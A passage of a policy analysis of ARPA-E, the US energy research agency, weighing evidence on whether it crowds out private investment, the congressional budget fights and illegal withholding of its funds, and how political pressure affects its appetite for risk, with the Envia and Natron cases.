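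Heritage took its evidence from GAO, which had looked at 44 small and medium-sized companies with ARPA-E awards. Eighteen of them had already received private investment for a similar technology, and 12 of those planned to use the ARPA-E money to advance or speed up the privately funded work. Heritage suspected that ARPA-E favored companies that already had funding because they would make the program look successful.

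This argument is serious. It holds that investors compete to find good ideas, so a good energy technology will usually find a backer. ARPA-E has to defend its budget every year, and the easiest way is to point to companies that went on to raise private money. It therefore has a reason to pick companies that investors already like. Taxpayers then pay for work that would have happened anyway. On this view, the agency's list of successes proves only that it can recognize a promising company, and too few failures would be a bad sign.

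Some critics also object to the government choosing technologies at all. Marlo Lewis, a fellow at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *President Trump Proposes Reducing and Refocusing Environment And Energy Spending* that companies already have the money and the incentive to do what ARPA-E does. He adds that people don't need the government's guidance to make their own energy choices. Another reason given in the budget documents is that ARPA-E overlaps with other federal programs.

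Heritage would have DOE do basic research and leave private companies to turn the results into products with their own money. That would rule out everything ARPA-E does. In its 2027 request, DOE classifies three quarters of the agency's budget as applied research and the rest as experimental development. Someone who thinks the government should fund only basic research can accept every success that ARPA-E reports and still want to close it. Evidence can test only the factual parts of the case for abolition, above all the claim that private investors would have paid for the work.

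### Would private investors have paid?

Earlier investment in a similar technology doesn't settle whether public money replaced private money, even though GAO's count of 18 out of 44 (41%) looks bad for an agency that exists to fund what investors won't. A startup with $5 million from investors and $2.5 million from ARPA-E might use the grant for a riskier version of its technology that the investors had refused to fund, or to do the same work a year sooner. Or the investors might put in $2.5 million less than they had intended, in which case the public has bought nothing. Only the last is full crowding out, and GAO's figures don't show which of the three happened. GAO itself thought ARPA-E's money complemented private funding.

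SWITCHES, a program that the National Academies examined in 2017, shows more directly what industry was willing to do. It paid for 14 projects on new semiconductor materials for power electronics, the devices that control electric current in motors, cars and the grid. Silicon dominates that market because it is cheap and has established suppliers. A new material might take ten years to become profitable, and the equipment to make it is very expensive. Most major manufacturers did not take part, even though ARPA-E was sharing the cost. The committee counted this as a weakness, because there might be nobody to manufacture the result of a successful project. But it is hard to believe that the same companies would have paid for the research on their own.

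A single program could be an exception, so a proper test has to compare ARPA-E's projects with similar ones that it did not fund.

### Patents and papers compared with other offices

Success is hard to measure at an agency like ARPA-E. Arati Prabhakar, then the director of DARPA, warned the 2017 committee that there are "no viable metrics for judging success" in transformational research. The committee tried to measure it anyway, partly because federal energy research gets more scrutiny than defense research. It had a consultant, Goldstein, compare ARPA-E's awards with those of EERE and of DOE's Office of Science, which mainly funds basic research. She left out projects led by national laboratories.

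| | ARPA-E | Office of Science | EERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards with at least one publication | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| Awards with at least one patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
| Money awarded per patent | $8.2 million | $18.1 million | $28.4 million |

Goldstein also adjusted for the size and length of the award, the type of recipient and the year. After these adjustments, ARPA-E no longer led the Office of Science in publishing, because its awards had been larger and somewhat longer, but it still led EERE. ARPA-E awards also had three times the odds of producing at least one patent that EERE awards had, and other inventors were more likely to cite ARPA-E patents.

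Comparing ARPA-E's patent count with the Office of Science's reveals little, because basic researchers seldom seek patents. EERE is a better match, but its mission also differs from ARPA-E's, and some of its awards fund work much closer to the market. Patents are also only an early sign of success. ARPA-E projects took four years on average to produce one, and most were less than four years old. A low count does not always mean failure. Established companies patented less than other recipients, but they may protect inventions by keeping them secret.

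The larger problem is that these figures don't show what ARPA-E's recipients would have done without the money. If the agency attracted more inventive applicants than EERE did, it would look better even if its grants changed nothing. The figures weaken the case for handing its work to EERE, as the 2020 budget proposed, but they provide little evidence about whether private investors could have done that work.

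### Startups that won and startups that lost

Rejected applicants make a better comparison, because they wanted the same money at the same time. In peer-reviewed work, researchers followed 25 startups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 and compared them with rejected applicants, startups in a related government program, and other similar clean energy startups. The ARPA-E startups were well ahead of all three groups in patenting. They also did better than the rejected applicants in raising venture capital, surviving, and reaching a sale or stock market listing, but not significantly better than the other clean energy startups.

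These findings partly support both sides. Companies that private investors funded without ARPA-E apparently did about as well in business as ARPA-E's companies, which fits the idea that the private sector is good at commercialization. But the privately funded companies patented less, so the findings do not show that private investors would have paid for the inventions. ARPA-E's companies may also have been working on harder problems, in which case doing equally well in business would be a good result. The comparison included only 25 ARPA-E companies, all from the agency's early days, so a few unusual ones could have shifted the averages, and a moderate advantage in business could have gone undetected.

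Other data from the agency's first years are more favorable to it. Firms with ARPA-E money had raised more private capital than other clean energy startups and were especially likely to be in the top tenth of fundraisers. The two results probably differ because the researchers counted different companies and years. Both make large-scale crowding out seem unlikely, though neither rules it out for particular companies.

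The second National Academies review, from August 2026, also compares companies that ARPA-E selected with rejected applicants. The selected companies later had more patents and more follow-on funding, according to Lowry, who wrote the National Academies' announcement. Grist describes the funded projects as "much more likely" to get both.

If private investors had been ready to step in, as the administration claimed in 2017, the rejected applicants should have found money elsewhere. On the whole they raised less than the winners, which counts against the claim. But the winners would also have raised more if ARPA-E had simply chosen the better companies and investors had later agreed with its choice. The agency turns down so many applicants that even a little skill at choosing would have left it with companies that had better prospects to begin with.

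Economists usually deal with this by comparing applicants just above a cutoff score with those just below it, who should be nearly identical. That is difficult at ARPA-E because its officials don't have to follow the reviewers' scores, so there is no sharp cutoff. Program directors can therefore back unpopular ideas, but it is harder to prove that they were right to do so.

There is some reason to question the review's independence. The National Academies (2026) list DOE as its sponsor, and ARPA-E funded it. Two committee members had conflicts of interest, which the National Academies disclosed and called unavoidable. One advised an investment firm that held stakes in companies funded by ARPA-E, and the other oversaw laboratory staff who had ARPA-E grants. But Congress ordered the review in a 2020 law and allowed the committee to recommend closing the agency. The conflicts are a reason to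 be somewhat more cautious about the committee's praise than about its patent counts, which other researchers can check.

### When others follow

The 2026 review also looked for effects on people who never received a grant. It measured "field crowding", meaning how far later patents cluster around the technology an ARPA-E team had worked on. This is closer to the opposite of crowding out private money. C3 Solutions' *ARPA-E* (2026), a paper from a conservative group that favors clean energy, reports that crowding increased significantly after around 40% of awards and did not change significantly after just over half.

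This bears more directly on the role of government than the money that funded companies raise. In their book, Cohen and Noll wanted public decisions to count the benefits to competitors. Investors earn nothing from those benefits, so they tend to spend too little on a project whose main use is to show others that an approach is worth trying. This is the standard economic reason for public funding of both basic and applied research. It also means that a company can go bankrupt and still have been a good use of public money, if others picked up its idea.

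The 40% figure doesn't prove that this happened. Program directors look for neglected fields in which progress has just become possible, and if they are good at it, some of those fields would have grown without them. A rise in patenting after an award could therefore reflect the directors' foresight, ARPA-E's influence, or both. Patents can also cluster around an idea that never becomes a useful product. Even so, the result fits poorly with Heritage's argument. If ARPA-E had mainly been following investors into popular technologies, many of those fields would probably have been busy before it arrived, with less room for growth afterward.

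Heritage's objection is stronger against SCALEUP, which makes later-stage awards. The committee recommended raising SCALEUP's budget from roughly $40 million to $120 million a year because companies at that stage have few other sources of money. But money might be scarce because investors have judged these companies poor investments. By this stage the technology has passed its first tests and the company has something to show a lender, so public funding needs more justification than it does for a first experiment.

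### Why the follow-on totals differ

ARPA-E's supporters most often cite follow-on funding, the money that projects raise from others after their award. The published totals vary a good deal.

| Date | Reported by | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | National Academies | More than $1.25 billion | Private money, 45 projects |
| March 2020 | Genatowski | More than $3.2 billion | Follow-on funding |
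| March 2026 | AAU | Nearly $15.2 billion | Private capital |
| August 2026 | Grist | More than $20 billion | Additional funding |
| September 2026 | C3 Solutions | Nearly $20 billion | Private money, 293 projects |

Most of the growth came with the passage of time. A company that won an award in 2012 may have raised its largest sums ten years later, and ARPA-E has kept adding new projects. The difference between the 2026 totals needs another explanation. A briefing sheet from the Association of American Universities (AAU, 2026) gave $15.2 billion in March. E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* took the same figure from the August review and attributed it to private equity investors. Grist took its $20 billion from that review too. The larger figure probably includes money from other kinds of investor, and perhaps from governments. Some of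 the gap could also be new money, since a single large company can change the total a lot. Fervo Energy, a geothermal company with an ARPA-E grant, went public in 2026.

Fervo is also an example of why the follow-on totals are a poor measure of what ARPA-E contributed. In 2019 the agency awarded the company $1.2 million to track how water moved through cracked rock deep underground, using fiber-optic cables and small seismic waves. According to C3 Solutions, that was an important gap to fill, but Fervo developed much of its core drilling technology with private capital. The totals presumably include everything the company raised later, which would attribute a very large sum to a small grant.

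C3 Solutions points out that the follow-on money is more than four times what ARPA-E spent. This is not a return on investment, because the government doesn't receive the money and the investors don't yet know whether they will get it back. By the same measure, Solyndra would have looked like a success, since private investors put in nearly twice what it drew from its federal loan. Follow-on funding shows that somebody with their own money at stake found a project promising, which is useful to know, but it does not show that the technology works or that the public grant made the difference.

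The number of projects that attracted private investment may be more informative than the total raised. The nearly $20 billion went to 293 of more than 1,750 projects, or about one in six. Not all the rest failed, since many are recent and others were run by universities that never planned to start a company. But a legislator who hears only that ARPA-E has multiplied its money by four will not be prepared to learn that most of its projects attracted no private investment.

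### Overlap and political choice

The administration called ARPA-E duplicative without naming a program it duplicated. Other DOE offices do work on batteries, solar power and fusion. In SWITCHES's field, DOE also backed an institute for manufacturing power electronics. ARPA-E saw the institute as complementary to its own projects, which aimed to create the materials and devices that such an institute would help companies make. Whether that is overlap depends on how broadly one defines the field. ARPA-E's program directors are supposed to check what other offices are doing before they propose anything, but an agency's own assurance that it avoids duplication is weak evidence.

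The administration also proposed to cut the offices that were to absorb ARPA-E's methods. If overlap had been its main concern, it would probably have moved ARPA-E's money to them. The 2018 request would have reduced EERE's budget by 69% from its 2016 level. PV Tech cites an analysis by The Hill in which the 2021 request would have halved DOE's energy research and development. An office losing half its money is unlikely to start taking more risks, and DOE's earlier attempt to run a high-risk research office inside its ordinary bureaucracy had achieved little. These budgets seem more like an attempt to shrink applied energy research in general than an attempt to remove overlap.

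The complaint about political choice is partly right. ARPA-E's priorities do follow the party in power, and DOE now promises to support "firm, baseload power" and American "energy dominance." But the change isn't only political. The 2026 committee advised the agency to move on from renewables and electric vehicles toward harder problems, and Grist notes that solar panels and batteries have become far cheaper since 2009. An outsider will often be unable to tell how much of a change in direction comes from an election and how much from changes in the technology.

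A consistent free-market critic would object to ARPA-E's current priorities as much as to its old ones. The second Trump administration can't easily make that objection, because it is using the agency to promote technologies it chose. That may help explain why it has asked to shrink ARPA-E rather than abolish it.

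## How Congress kept ARPA-E alive

Congress took up the first request to close ARPA-E in the summer of 2017, when Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House. House appropriators agreed to close the agency, but Senate appropriators refused. The final law gave ARPA-E more money than either chamber had proposed.

### The House and Senate disagree

The House energy and water subcommittee released its bill for fiscal 2018 on 27 June 2017, with no money for ARPA-E. *Standoff Looms Between House and Senate over DOE R&D Funding* (Thomas 2017) shows that the members followed the president's request only in part. They kept the Office of Science at $5.4 billion, where Trump had asked for a 17% cut, and cut the fossil and nuclear offices by only 5%, but they cut EERE by 47%. They seem to have agreed with the administration that companies should pay for a lot of applied research, but made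 exceptions for nuclear power and fossil fuels.

Lamar Alexander, a Republican from Tennessee, chaired the matching Senate subcommittee. At a hearing the week before, he had told Energy Secretary Rick Perry that closing ARPA-E was "not what we're going to do." Alexander called the agency a "big success" and suggested that its opponents associated it with climate policy. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, the Republican who chaired the Senate energy committee, told Perry that she was a "big fan" of ARPA-E. Perry neither defended nor disowned the closure, saying only that it was "worth having a conversation" about how DOE was organized.

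The leading Democrats were Dianne Feinstein of California, the senior Democrat on Alexander's subcommittee, and Marcy Kaptur of Ohio, her counterpart in the House. Both warned of job losses at DOE's national laboratories. Feinstein listed the expected losses laboratory by laboratory, including a third of the staff at Oak Ridge, in Alexander's home state. These warnings helped ARPA-E because they gave even senators who cared nothing about the agency a reason to oppose the budget that would have closed it.

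On 20 July the full Senate committee approved its bill 30 to 1, giving ARPA-E $330 million, 7.8% more than the year before. *Senate Spending Bill Boosts DOE Office of Science, ARPA-E, and NNSA* (Ambrose, 2017) quotes the committee's report, which explains how members want the money used. The committee wrote that it "definitively rejects this short-sighted proposal." It told DOE not to spend any money to "plan or execute the termination of ARPA–E," and to keep approving new calls for applications.

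Alexander got much of what he wanted. He pointed out that the bill gave the Office of Science, ARPA-E and the Army Corps of Engineers more than any previous regular spending bill had. It also included $381 million for a new generation of supercomputers, the first of which later went to Oak Ridge. To help pay for this, he dropped the American contribution to ITER, an international fusion reactor in France. He also agreed with Trump that DOE's main loan guarantee program should end.

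The committee needed something to cut, and it chose the DOE loan program that had backed Solyndra while increasing ARPA-E's funding. Feinstein objected that DOE's loan programs had lent more than $30 billion and brought in more for the Treasury than they had cost. Alexander called the program a lower priority, and it is unclear whether the Solyndra scandal influenced his choice.

The Democrats got less out of the bill, but every Democrat on the committee voted for it. It still cut the applied research offices by 8%, and it reduced civilian spending by $415 million while raising defense spending by $1 billion.

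### Why the final figure was higher

*Final FY18 Appropriations* (Thomas, 2018) reports that the final law gave ARPA-E $353 million, 15% more than in 2017. Early in 2018 the two parties had agreed to raise the legal caps on total spending, so appropriators could give more to nearly every program. EERE got 11% more, the nuclear office 19% and fossil research 9%. The increase is therefore weak evidence that Congress especially favored ARPA-E. The Senate committee's vote in July 2017 is better evidence, because money for civilian programs was shrinking at the time.

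The negotiators also agreed that instructions in the two committees' reports would stand unless the final agreement specifically overrode them, so the Senate's ban on planning the closure presumably survived. These instructions are not law, but DOE has a strong reason to follow them because the same committees write its next budget.

### Who lobbied for the agency

By 2019 Democrats controlled the House, and the House too was trying to restore ARPA-E's funding. OMB, the president's budget office, objected that this "makes little strategic sense" when other DOE offices already did applied research. The Global Energy Institute, the energy arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, called OMB's logic "extremely weak." It quoted the budget request in which DOE asked Congress to close ARPA-E but described the agency's role in the department as "unique."

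The institute had joined a coalition of 88 organizations asking Congress to increase ARPA-E's funding. It claimed that businesses, universities and environmental groups all supported the agency. Secretary Perry, whose department was asking for the agency's closure, had also just recorded a video promoting its annual conference.

The Chamber's support was awkward for an administration that had claimed businesses would pay for this research themselves. Companies have reason to like a program that gives them money, so the Chamber's opinion doesn't settle whether the grants are worthwhile. But the Chamber's support let Republicans vote for ARPA-E without seeming to vote against business.

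Universities lobbied as well. In March 2026 the Association of American Universities circulated a one-page summary describing ARPA-E projects at universities, small businesses and national laboratories "in nearly every state." ARPA-E has funded more than 1,700 projects, so many members of Congress can find one in their own state or district.

Cohen and Noll warned in *The Technology Pork Barrel* that jobs and contracts in many districts make a bad project hard to stop. ARPA-E has supporters in many places but avoids most of this problem because its awards are small. Losing one $2.5 million award does a state very little harm, and few senators would fight to keep it. The agency can therefore have broad support while its managers remain free to end individual projects.

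It is unclear how many votes ARPA-E has changed by having projects in nearly every state. Alexander and Murkowski praised its contribution to energy research, not its spending in Tennessee or Alaska. The wide spread of projects also did not prevent the cut in 2026.

### What the Energy Act of 2020 added

Congress passed the Energy Act of 2020 that December, as part of a large spending package. Trump signed it, although earlier that year he had asked Congress to close ARPA-E. The act raised the agency's authorization ceiling in steps to $761 million for 2025.

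The act also widened ARPA-E's goals. Congress originally told the agency to reduce energy imports and emissions and to improve efficiency. According to the National Academies, the agency now also has to improve the handling of radioactive waste and spent nuclear fuel, and to make energy infrastructure more resilient, reliable and secure. These additions gave members of Congress who cared little about emissions more reasons to support the agency.

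The act also ordered the review that the National Academies published in August 2026, and invited the reviewers to say what other DOE programs could learn from ARPA-E. The reviewers concluded that Congress should keep funding the agency reliably. Because they were free to recommend closure, their support is more useful to ARPA-E's defenders than praise from a lobbying group. Lowry reported that Gary Marchant, the law professor who chaired the committee, called ARPA-E "indispensable to U.S. energy innovation." But the review came out during the 2027 budget process, after House appropriators had chosen to cut the agency's budget.

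### The $91 million that DOE held back

In the spring of 2017, applicants who had won ARPA-E awards began to hear that DOE was indefinitely holding up money Congress had appropriated for them. Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Perry about it in April. When this didn't help, she asked GAO to investigate. In June, DOE released the fiscal 2016 money it was holding, according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *GAO Finds Trump Administration Illegally withheld ARPA-E Funds* (2017).

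Her staff then suspected that DOE was holding back other money and asked GAO to look into that too. In September ARPA-E officials confirmed to GAO that DOE had instructed them not to commit the $91 million that Trump had proposed to cancel or spend on closing the agency. That was about 30% of ARPA-E's appropriation for the year.

GAO raised the matter with DOE's lawyers on 28 September and sent them formal questions a week later. DOE's acting general counsel consulted OMB and replied on 29 November, conceding that there had been "limited oral conversations" about withholding the money. The acting general counsel added that the lawyers had explained the law to the officials involved after learning of the conversations, and that ARPA-E could now use the money.

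GAO ruled on 12 December that the withholding had been illegal. OMB had already instructed agencies not to withhold money just because a president had proposed to cancel it. GAO also confirmed that the Impoundment Control Act covers no-year money, which never expires, so DOE could not argue that ARPA-E had merely delayed spending it. Because DOE had released the money, GAO did not send Congress the formal report that the act otherwise requires. Johnson called the withholding illegal and said Congress would not allow it.

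A violation depends on whether officials clearly intended to withhold the money, and ARPA-E's officials admitted withholding it on purpose. If they had said they were still designing programs for the money, GAO would have had a much harder time establishing a violation.

The withholding was harder to discover because the order was given orally, and DOE's accounts still showed the full $91 million as available to ARPA-E. Anyone checking them would have seen only an agency that was slow to spend. The order came to light because applicants had complained about a different delay and Johnson's staff kept looking. As a member of the minority party, she could not call a hearing on her own, but GAO takes up complaints from individual members of Congress, and even from people who expected to receive the money.

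### The delay that GAO allowed

The applicants had complained about DOE's check of new awards against the administration's priorities. GAO's *New Process to Review Financial Assistance for Research Projects Created Uncertainty* (2018) traces the delay to 6 April 2017, a month before the formal check began. ARPA-E officials told GAO that DOE's deputy chief of staff had ordered them that day, again orally, to stop negotiating awards. The DOE office that coordinated the check said it knew of no such order.

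The reviewers asked, among other things, whether Congress had required the spending and whether private companies were already funding the technology. They approved more than half of ARPA-E's money on 18 May and 93% by 25 August. They canceled one call for applications, for work on lifelike three-dimensional images of people that would let more people work from home. DOE said the cancellation was partly because companies were already funding the technology.

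GAO decided that the president did not have to report this delay to Congress, because DOE had paused the awards to check them and then let nearly all of them go ahead. DOE had held back the $91 million, however, while it waited for Congress to take the money away.

The lawful delay may still have done more immediate harm than the illegal one, because the check affected 68 awards for teams that were ready to begin, while the $91 million did not yet belong to any project. GAO interviewed ten of the teams, and all said they might need more time to finish. Nine had put off hiring. One company laid off two of its 15 employees, and another team missed two months of a three-month planting season. GAO did not pick the ten at random, so their experience may not be typical.

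ARPA-E could do little to reassure applicants. It asked the deputy chief of staff three times what it could tell them, and drafted a message that DOE never approved. For fiscal 2018, DOE moved the check to an earlier stage, before ARPA-E published its calls. This spared applicants the uncertainty, but it also meant outsiders might never learn that DOE had rejected a program.

### How much protection is left

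GAO applied the same law to another DOE program in *Application of the Impoundment Control Act to Renew America's Schools Program Appropriations* (2025). Congress had provided $100 million a year for energy improvements in schools. DOE invited a third round of applications in December 2024, then held up the awards to check them against the new administration's priorities. By the time GAO ruled, DOE had committed only 17% of the money for 2025, and OMB had asked Congress to cancel roughly what was left in the program. DOE called the holdup an ordinary delay, but GAO found it illegal, citing its 2017 decision on ARPA-E.

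This seems to contradict what GAO decided about ARPA-E's awards in 2018, since DOE was checking applications against a president's priorities in both cases. Part of the difference is that the earlier check ended within months and DOE released the money, while it gave no clear plan for spending the schools money.

The wording of the appropriation also matters. Congress had set aside the schools money for one purpose, which left DOE little discretion. An agency has more freedom with a lump sum it may spend on many things. GAO pointed to a 1982 case in which the Reagan administration ended fossil energy research it disliked. That was legal because DOE could spend the money on other research the law allowed.

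Congress gives ARPA-E a lump sum, so a president could probably have the agency drop one research program and fund another he prefers, as long as it spends the money. The Impoundment Control Act protects the size of ARPA-E's budget better than it protects the choice of projects.

Even that protection depends on enforcement, and the act carries no penalties. *Appropriated, but Unobligated*, an analysis from Columbia Law School's Sabin Center, explains that the comptroller general, who heads GAO, can sue to release money. Only one has done so, in 1975, and the case ended without a ruling when the money became available. GAO otherwise relies on publicity and on officials' willingness to obey.

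That was enough in 2017, when DOE's lawyers accepted GAO's reading of the law. In May 2025 GAO found that the Department of Transportation had illegally withheld money for electric vehicle chargers. OMB called the decision "wrong and legally indefensible" and told the department to disregard it.

Researchers waiting for an award probably can't enforce the Impoundment Control Act themselves. In *Global Health Council v. Trump*, a federal appeals court in Washington held that only the comptroller general can sue over a violation. A Supreme Court emergency order of September 2025 suggests that a majority of the justices may agree, though it did not settle the question. A federal judge in Rhode Island has taken a broader view of who can sue. Other laws may help, since a group of states won an order releasing the charger money for 14 of them without relying on the act.

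Gene Dodaro's 15-year term as comptroller general, the head of GAO, was due to finish at the end of 2025. Trump can choose Dodaro's successor only from a list that congressional leaders of both parties draw up, and he cannot fire the person he appoints. The next comptroller general will decide whether GAO sues.

In 2025 OMB also took down its public data on how it releases appropriated money to agencies. GAO said the law required OMB to publish the data, and a federal court ordered OMB to restore them that summer. The data would not have revealed the 2017 withholding, because OMB had already released that money to DOE. They are more useful when OMB itself withholds money.

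ARPA-E's project money does not expire, so an administration can't get rid of it simply by holding it until the fiscal year ends, and a later administration can spend it. A long delay would still hurt researchers.

### Cancellations in 2025 and 2026

DOE canceled 345 projects in 2025, more than ever before, and its science and energy innovation offices made fewer new awards than in any other recent year, according to the EFI Foundation (2026). The department issued only 11 new calls for applications, and most of its new awards came from calls that the Biden administration had opened.

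In October 2025, DOE announced that it was ending 321 awards worth about $7.5 billion, and it named ARPA-E among the offices that had made them. ARPA-E's share of the money was probably tiny, since its awards are small, and the cancellations mainly affected other offices.

A federal court later found the October terminations unconstitutional because DOE had chosen awards largely by whether the recipient's state had voted for Trump. Having projects in nearly every state may win an agency support in Congress, but here DOE used recipients' locations against them. The ruling did not quickly restore the money. Climate Power, an advocacy group that opposes the cancellations, estimates in *$24B in U.S. Energy Projects Stalled as Trump's War Sends Costs Soaring* that more than 90% of the affected recipients had still heard nothing conclusive from DOE.

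ARPA-E has kept making awards in areas such as long-duration energy storage, fusion and critical minerals, Grist reported in August 2026. On 2 December it announced FASTER, which is meant to fund exploratory research more quickly, according to Patel (2026), in *ARPA-E Launches FASTER to Accelerate the Discovery of Breakthrough Energy Technologies*. In the spring of 2017, by contrast, ARPA-E could not even finish negotiating awards it had already decided to make.

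### A smaller budget

Congress has protected ARPA-E's existence better than its budget. For 2026 it settled on $350 million, more than Trump requested but less than the previous year's figure. A general shortage of money does not explain the cut, since the whole energy and water bill grew by about 1% that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026).

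For 2027 the House Appropriations Committee has proposed $300 million for ARPA-E, again between the request and the previous year's figure. Total spending in its bill would also grow by about 1%, or $768 million. But the agency that looks after nuclear weapons would get about $1.7 billion more, so spending on everything else would have to shrink by about $900 million in total. Feinstein complained of a similar squeeze in 2017, when Alexander's committee still gave ARPA-E more money.

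Some of the agency's strongest defenders are no longer in Congress. Alexander retired from the Senate in 2021, and Feinstein and Johnson died in 2023. Their absence may have made the agency easier to cut, but it may matter more that the president now proposes to shrink it rather than close it. A member who wants to save money can accept part of the cut without voting to abolish the agency. House appropriators were willing to give ARPA-E nothing in 2017. They now want to give it $100 million more than the president does, which would still reduce its budget.

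The House committee probably approved its bill on 20 May 2026. Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Energy and Water Development* (2026), a listing on a site that tracks congressional events, gives that date for the full committee's session and 15 May for the subcommittee's, and both dates match the committee's own notices. The Congressional Research Service gives 22 April for the committee's approval.

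The Senate Appropriations Committee published its energy and water bill on 12 November, but the announcement didn't include a figure for ARPA-E. The committee released the last of its 2027 bills four days later. In early December, the two chambers still had to agree on a final text.

Congress avoided a shutdown in October by passing a stopgap funding law that expires on 11 December 2026. If Congress can't agree on a full-year law and extends the stopgap through September 2027, ARPA-E would probably keep about $350 million, which is $50 million more than the House committee has proposed.

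## What political pressure did to ARPA-E's appetite for risk

Congress kept ARPA-E open, but years of hostile budget requests can still make an agency timid. Its officials might avoid the projects most likely to fail, or prefer ones that will produce results they can show by the next budget hearing. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because nobody reports on a research program that a program director decided not to propose.

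### How a small chance of scandal changes the sums

A hypothetical award shows why even brave officials might become cautious. It costs $2.5 million, about ARPA-E's average. The public gains $100 million if the project works and nothing if it fails. The award is worth making if the chance of success is above 2.5%, or one in 40, because the expected gain is then greater than the cost.

Now suppose that 2% of failures turn into scandals, and that each scandal costs the agency $150 million of future budget. (The 2027 request would cut ARPA-E by about that much, though no scandal prompted it.) Every failure then has an expected political cost of $3 million, which is more than the award itself. If p is the chance of success, the award is worth making only when

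100p > 2.5 + 3(1 − p)

which gives p > 5.5/103, or about 5.3%. The threshold has more than doubled, though nothing about the research has changed. An agency that follows this rule will turn down every project with a chance between 2.5% and 5.3%, and those are the long shots that Congress created ARPA-E to fund.

Funding many projects at once doesn't solve the problem, because it raises the chance of a scandal along with the chance of a success. Suppose the agency makes 40 such awards, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that all 40 fail is 0.95^40, or about 13%. Each project also has a 1.9% chance of failing and causing a scandal, so the chance of at least one scandal is about 54%. With 80 awards, the chance that all fail drops below 2%, but the chance of a scandal rises to 78%. On average, the 40 awards would bring the public $200 million for $100 million, but the expected cost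 of scandals, $114 million, would exceed the $100 million gain.

Whether a budget cut hurts the public depends on what the agency would have done with the money. In the example, the $150 million would have paid for 60 more awards and brought in $300 million on average, so the cut leaves the public $150 million worse off, even after counting the money taxpayers keep. If the agency's later projects were likely to be poor, the cut would do the public little harm, and an official who avoided long shots to protect the budget would be serving the agency at the public's expense.

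The threshold depends heavily on how often a failure becomes a scandal:

| Share of failures that become scandals | Lowest chance of success worth funding |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| 0.2% | 2.8% |
| 2% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 15.2% |

For ARPA-E, 2% is probably far too high an estimate of how often a failed project causes a scandal. Nobody has published how many of its more than 1,750 projects failed. But if even 500 did, a 2% rate would have produced about ten scandals, and the agency has had none close to the scale of Solyndra. At the 0.2% rate, the political damage hardly matters. But officials act on the risk they fear, which may be much higher than ARPA-E's record justifies.

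### How ARPA-E limits the damage

Small awards probably do the most to keep that rate down, since no single failure can cost anything like Solyndra's half a billion dollars.

ARPA-E also stops projects early, which lets it present an ended project as good management. Louis Schick, an investor on the committee that reviewed the agency in 2017, said in Inside Climate News' *ARPA-E on Track to Boost U.S. Energy, Report Says* that stopping is not a failure once you learn that something can't be done: "It's a failure if you keep going." *Advanced Research Projects Agency*, the ARPA-E section of the Department of Energy's 2027 request, describes "strict technical and commercialization milestones" that let the agency move its money toward "only the most promising technologies."

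Strict milestones can discourage risk-taking, however. The National Academies' 2017 review cited the economist Manso, who argued that short-term contracts with strict rules for termination suit research that improves a known technology, while research into something new needs long time horizons and tolerance for early failures. A team that expects to lose its money at the first missed milestone has good reason to promise only what it knows it can do.

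ARPA-E's program directors seem to have been more flexible than the budget language suggests. The National Academies found that the directors rewrote milestones with the teams as results came in. The directors recommended ending a project when it had repeatedly missed its milestones and looked unlikely to recover. This is a sensible way to run exploratory research, but it is harder to explain to an appropriator than a strict rule.

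Finally, the agency publishes its successes. C3 Solutions reports that by 2026 ARPA-E's support had helped create 181 companies, and that there had been 38 "exits" (mergers, acquisitions or stock market listings) at a combined valuation of more than $23 billion. A friendly member of Congress can cite these figures when a project fails. But the count of companies created doesn't fall when one closes, and the total for follow-on investment presumably still includes money that investors later lost.

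The counts may also lead the agency to pick projects that investors already like, as Heritage suspected. ARPA-E's way of protecting itself from one kind of political pressure could therefore make it more cautious.

### Envia's record battery

Envia Systems, a California battery startup, won $4 million in ARPA-E's first round in 2009 for work with Argonne National Laboratory. Envia aimed for a battery that stored 400 watt-hours per kilogram, enough to drive a car 300 miles on one charge, at half the cost of existing technology. Physics Today's *Clean-energy startups secure private investment* (2011) relayed a New York Times report that six companies from the first round, apparently including Envia, had raised $108 million privately.

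Quartz's *Envia the mysterious story of the battery startup* gives the fullest account of what followed. In February 2012 Arun Majumdar, ARPA-E's director, showed a slide of Envia's team on three giant screens at the agency's annual summit and told the audience about the company's world record for energy density. The next month he told Congress that Envia's battery was "not yet ready for prime time" but would halve the cost of batteries if it became ready. MIT Technology Review's *The sad story of the battery breakthrough* calls Envia a "poster child" for ARPA-E and says the director often cited it.

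General Motors (GM) signed a contract in November 2012 to pay Envia $2 million a quarter to develop batteries for two cars, one with a range of 200 miles. By the end of February 2013, GM's tests had failed to reproduce the record. A report from a Navy laboratory helps explain why. Envia's cell had stored about 400 watt-hours per kilogram only in its first three charging cycles. It stored 290 by the 25th cycle and 222 by the 409th. Envia had also described a crucial part of the cell as its own, though it had bought material for that part from a Japanese supplier. GM accused the company of misrepresenting its technology and canceled the contract in August 2013. Envia replied that it had built the cell only to prove a concept, and that ARPA-E had known about the outside suppliers.

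ARPA-E's $4 million was a reasonable bet on a hard problem, and the project did produce a cell that briefly performed as Envia had announced. The agency's mistake was to celebrate so early. In the spring of 2012, MIT Technology Review had found that the cells lost capacity too quickly for use in cars. Majumdar did warn Congress that the battery wasn't ready, but in Quartz's view many listeners, including GM, gave more attention to his next sentence.

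Quartz warned that Envia could become "another punching bag" for critics of federal battery funding. Majumdar left the government in 2012 and joined Envia's board early the next year. Quartz doesn't suggest that he did anything improper, but the timing would have looked bad at a hearing held by a hostile committee.

In 2014 DOE awarded Envia a further $3.8 million to keep working on the battery, according to Quartz's *After a bad year, a fallen Silicon Valley startup is back*. A research consortium of American carmakers, including GM, added a $7.7 million grant, partly with DOE's money. Envia's new chief executive told Quartz that the company was now "validating our technology before making wild claims." DOE could evidently still fund a company that had failed in public.

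### Natron's unfinished factory

Natron Energy got further than Envia, and its failure was larger. UC San Diego's *Demonstrating Natron Energy's Sodium-Ion Batteries for EV Fast Charging* describes early testing of Natron's batteries with support from ARPA-E's CHARGES program. The agency later gave the company $19.8 million, probably through SCALEUP, to help convert a lithium-ion battery plant in Michigan. The award was about eight times ARPA-E's average.

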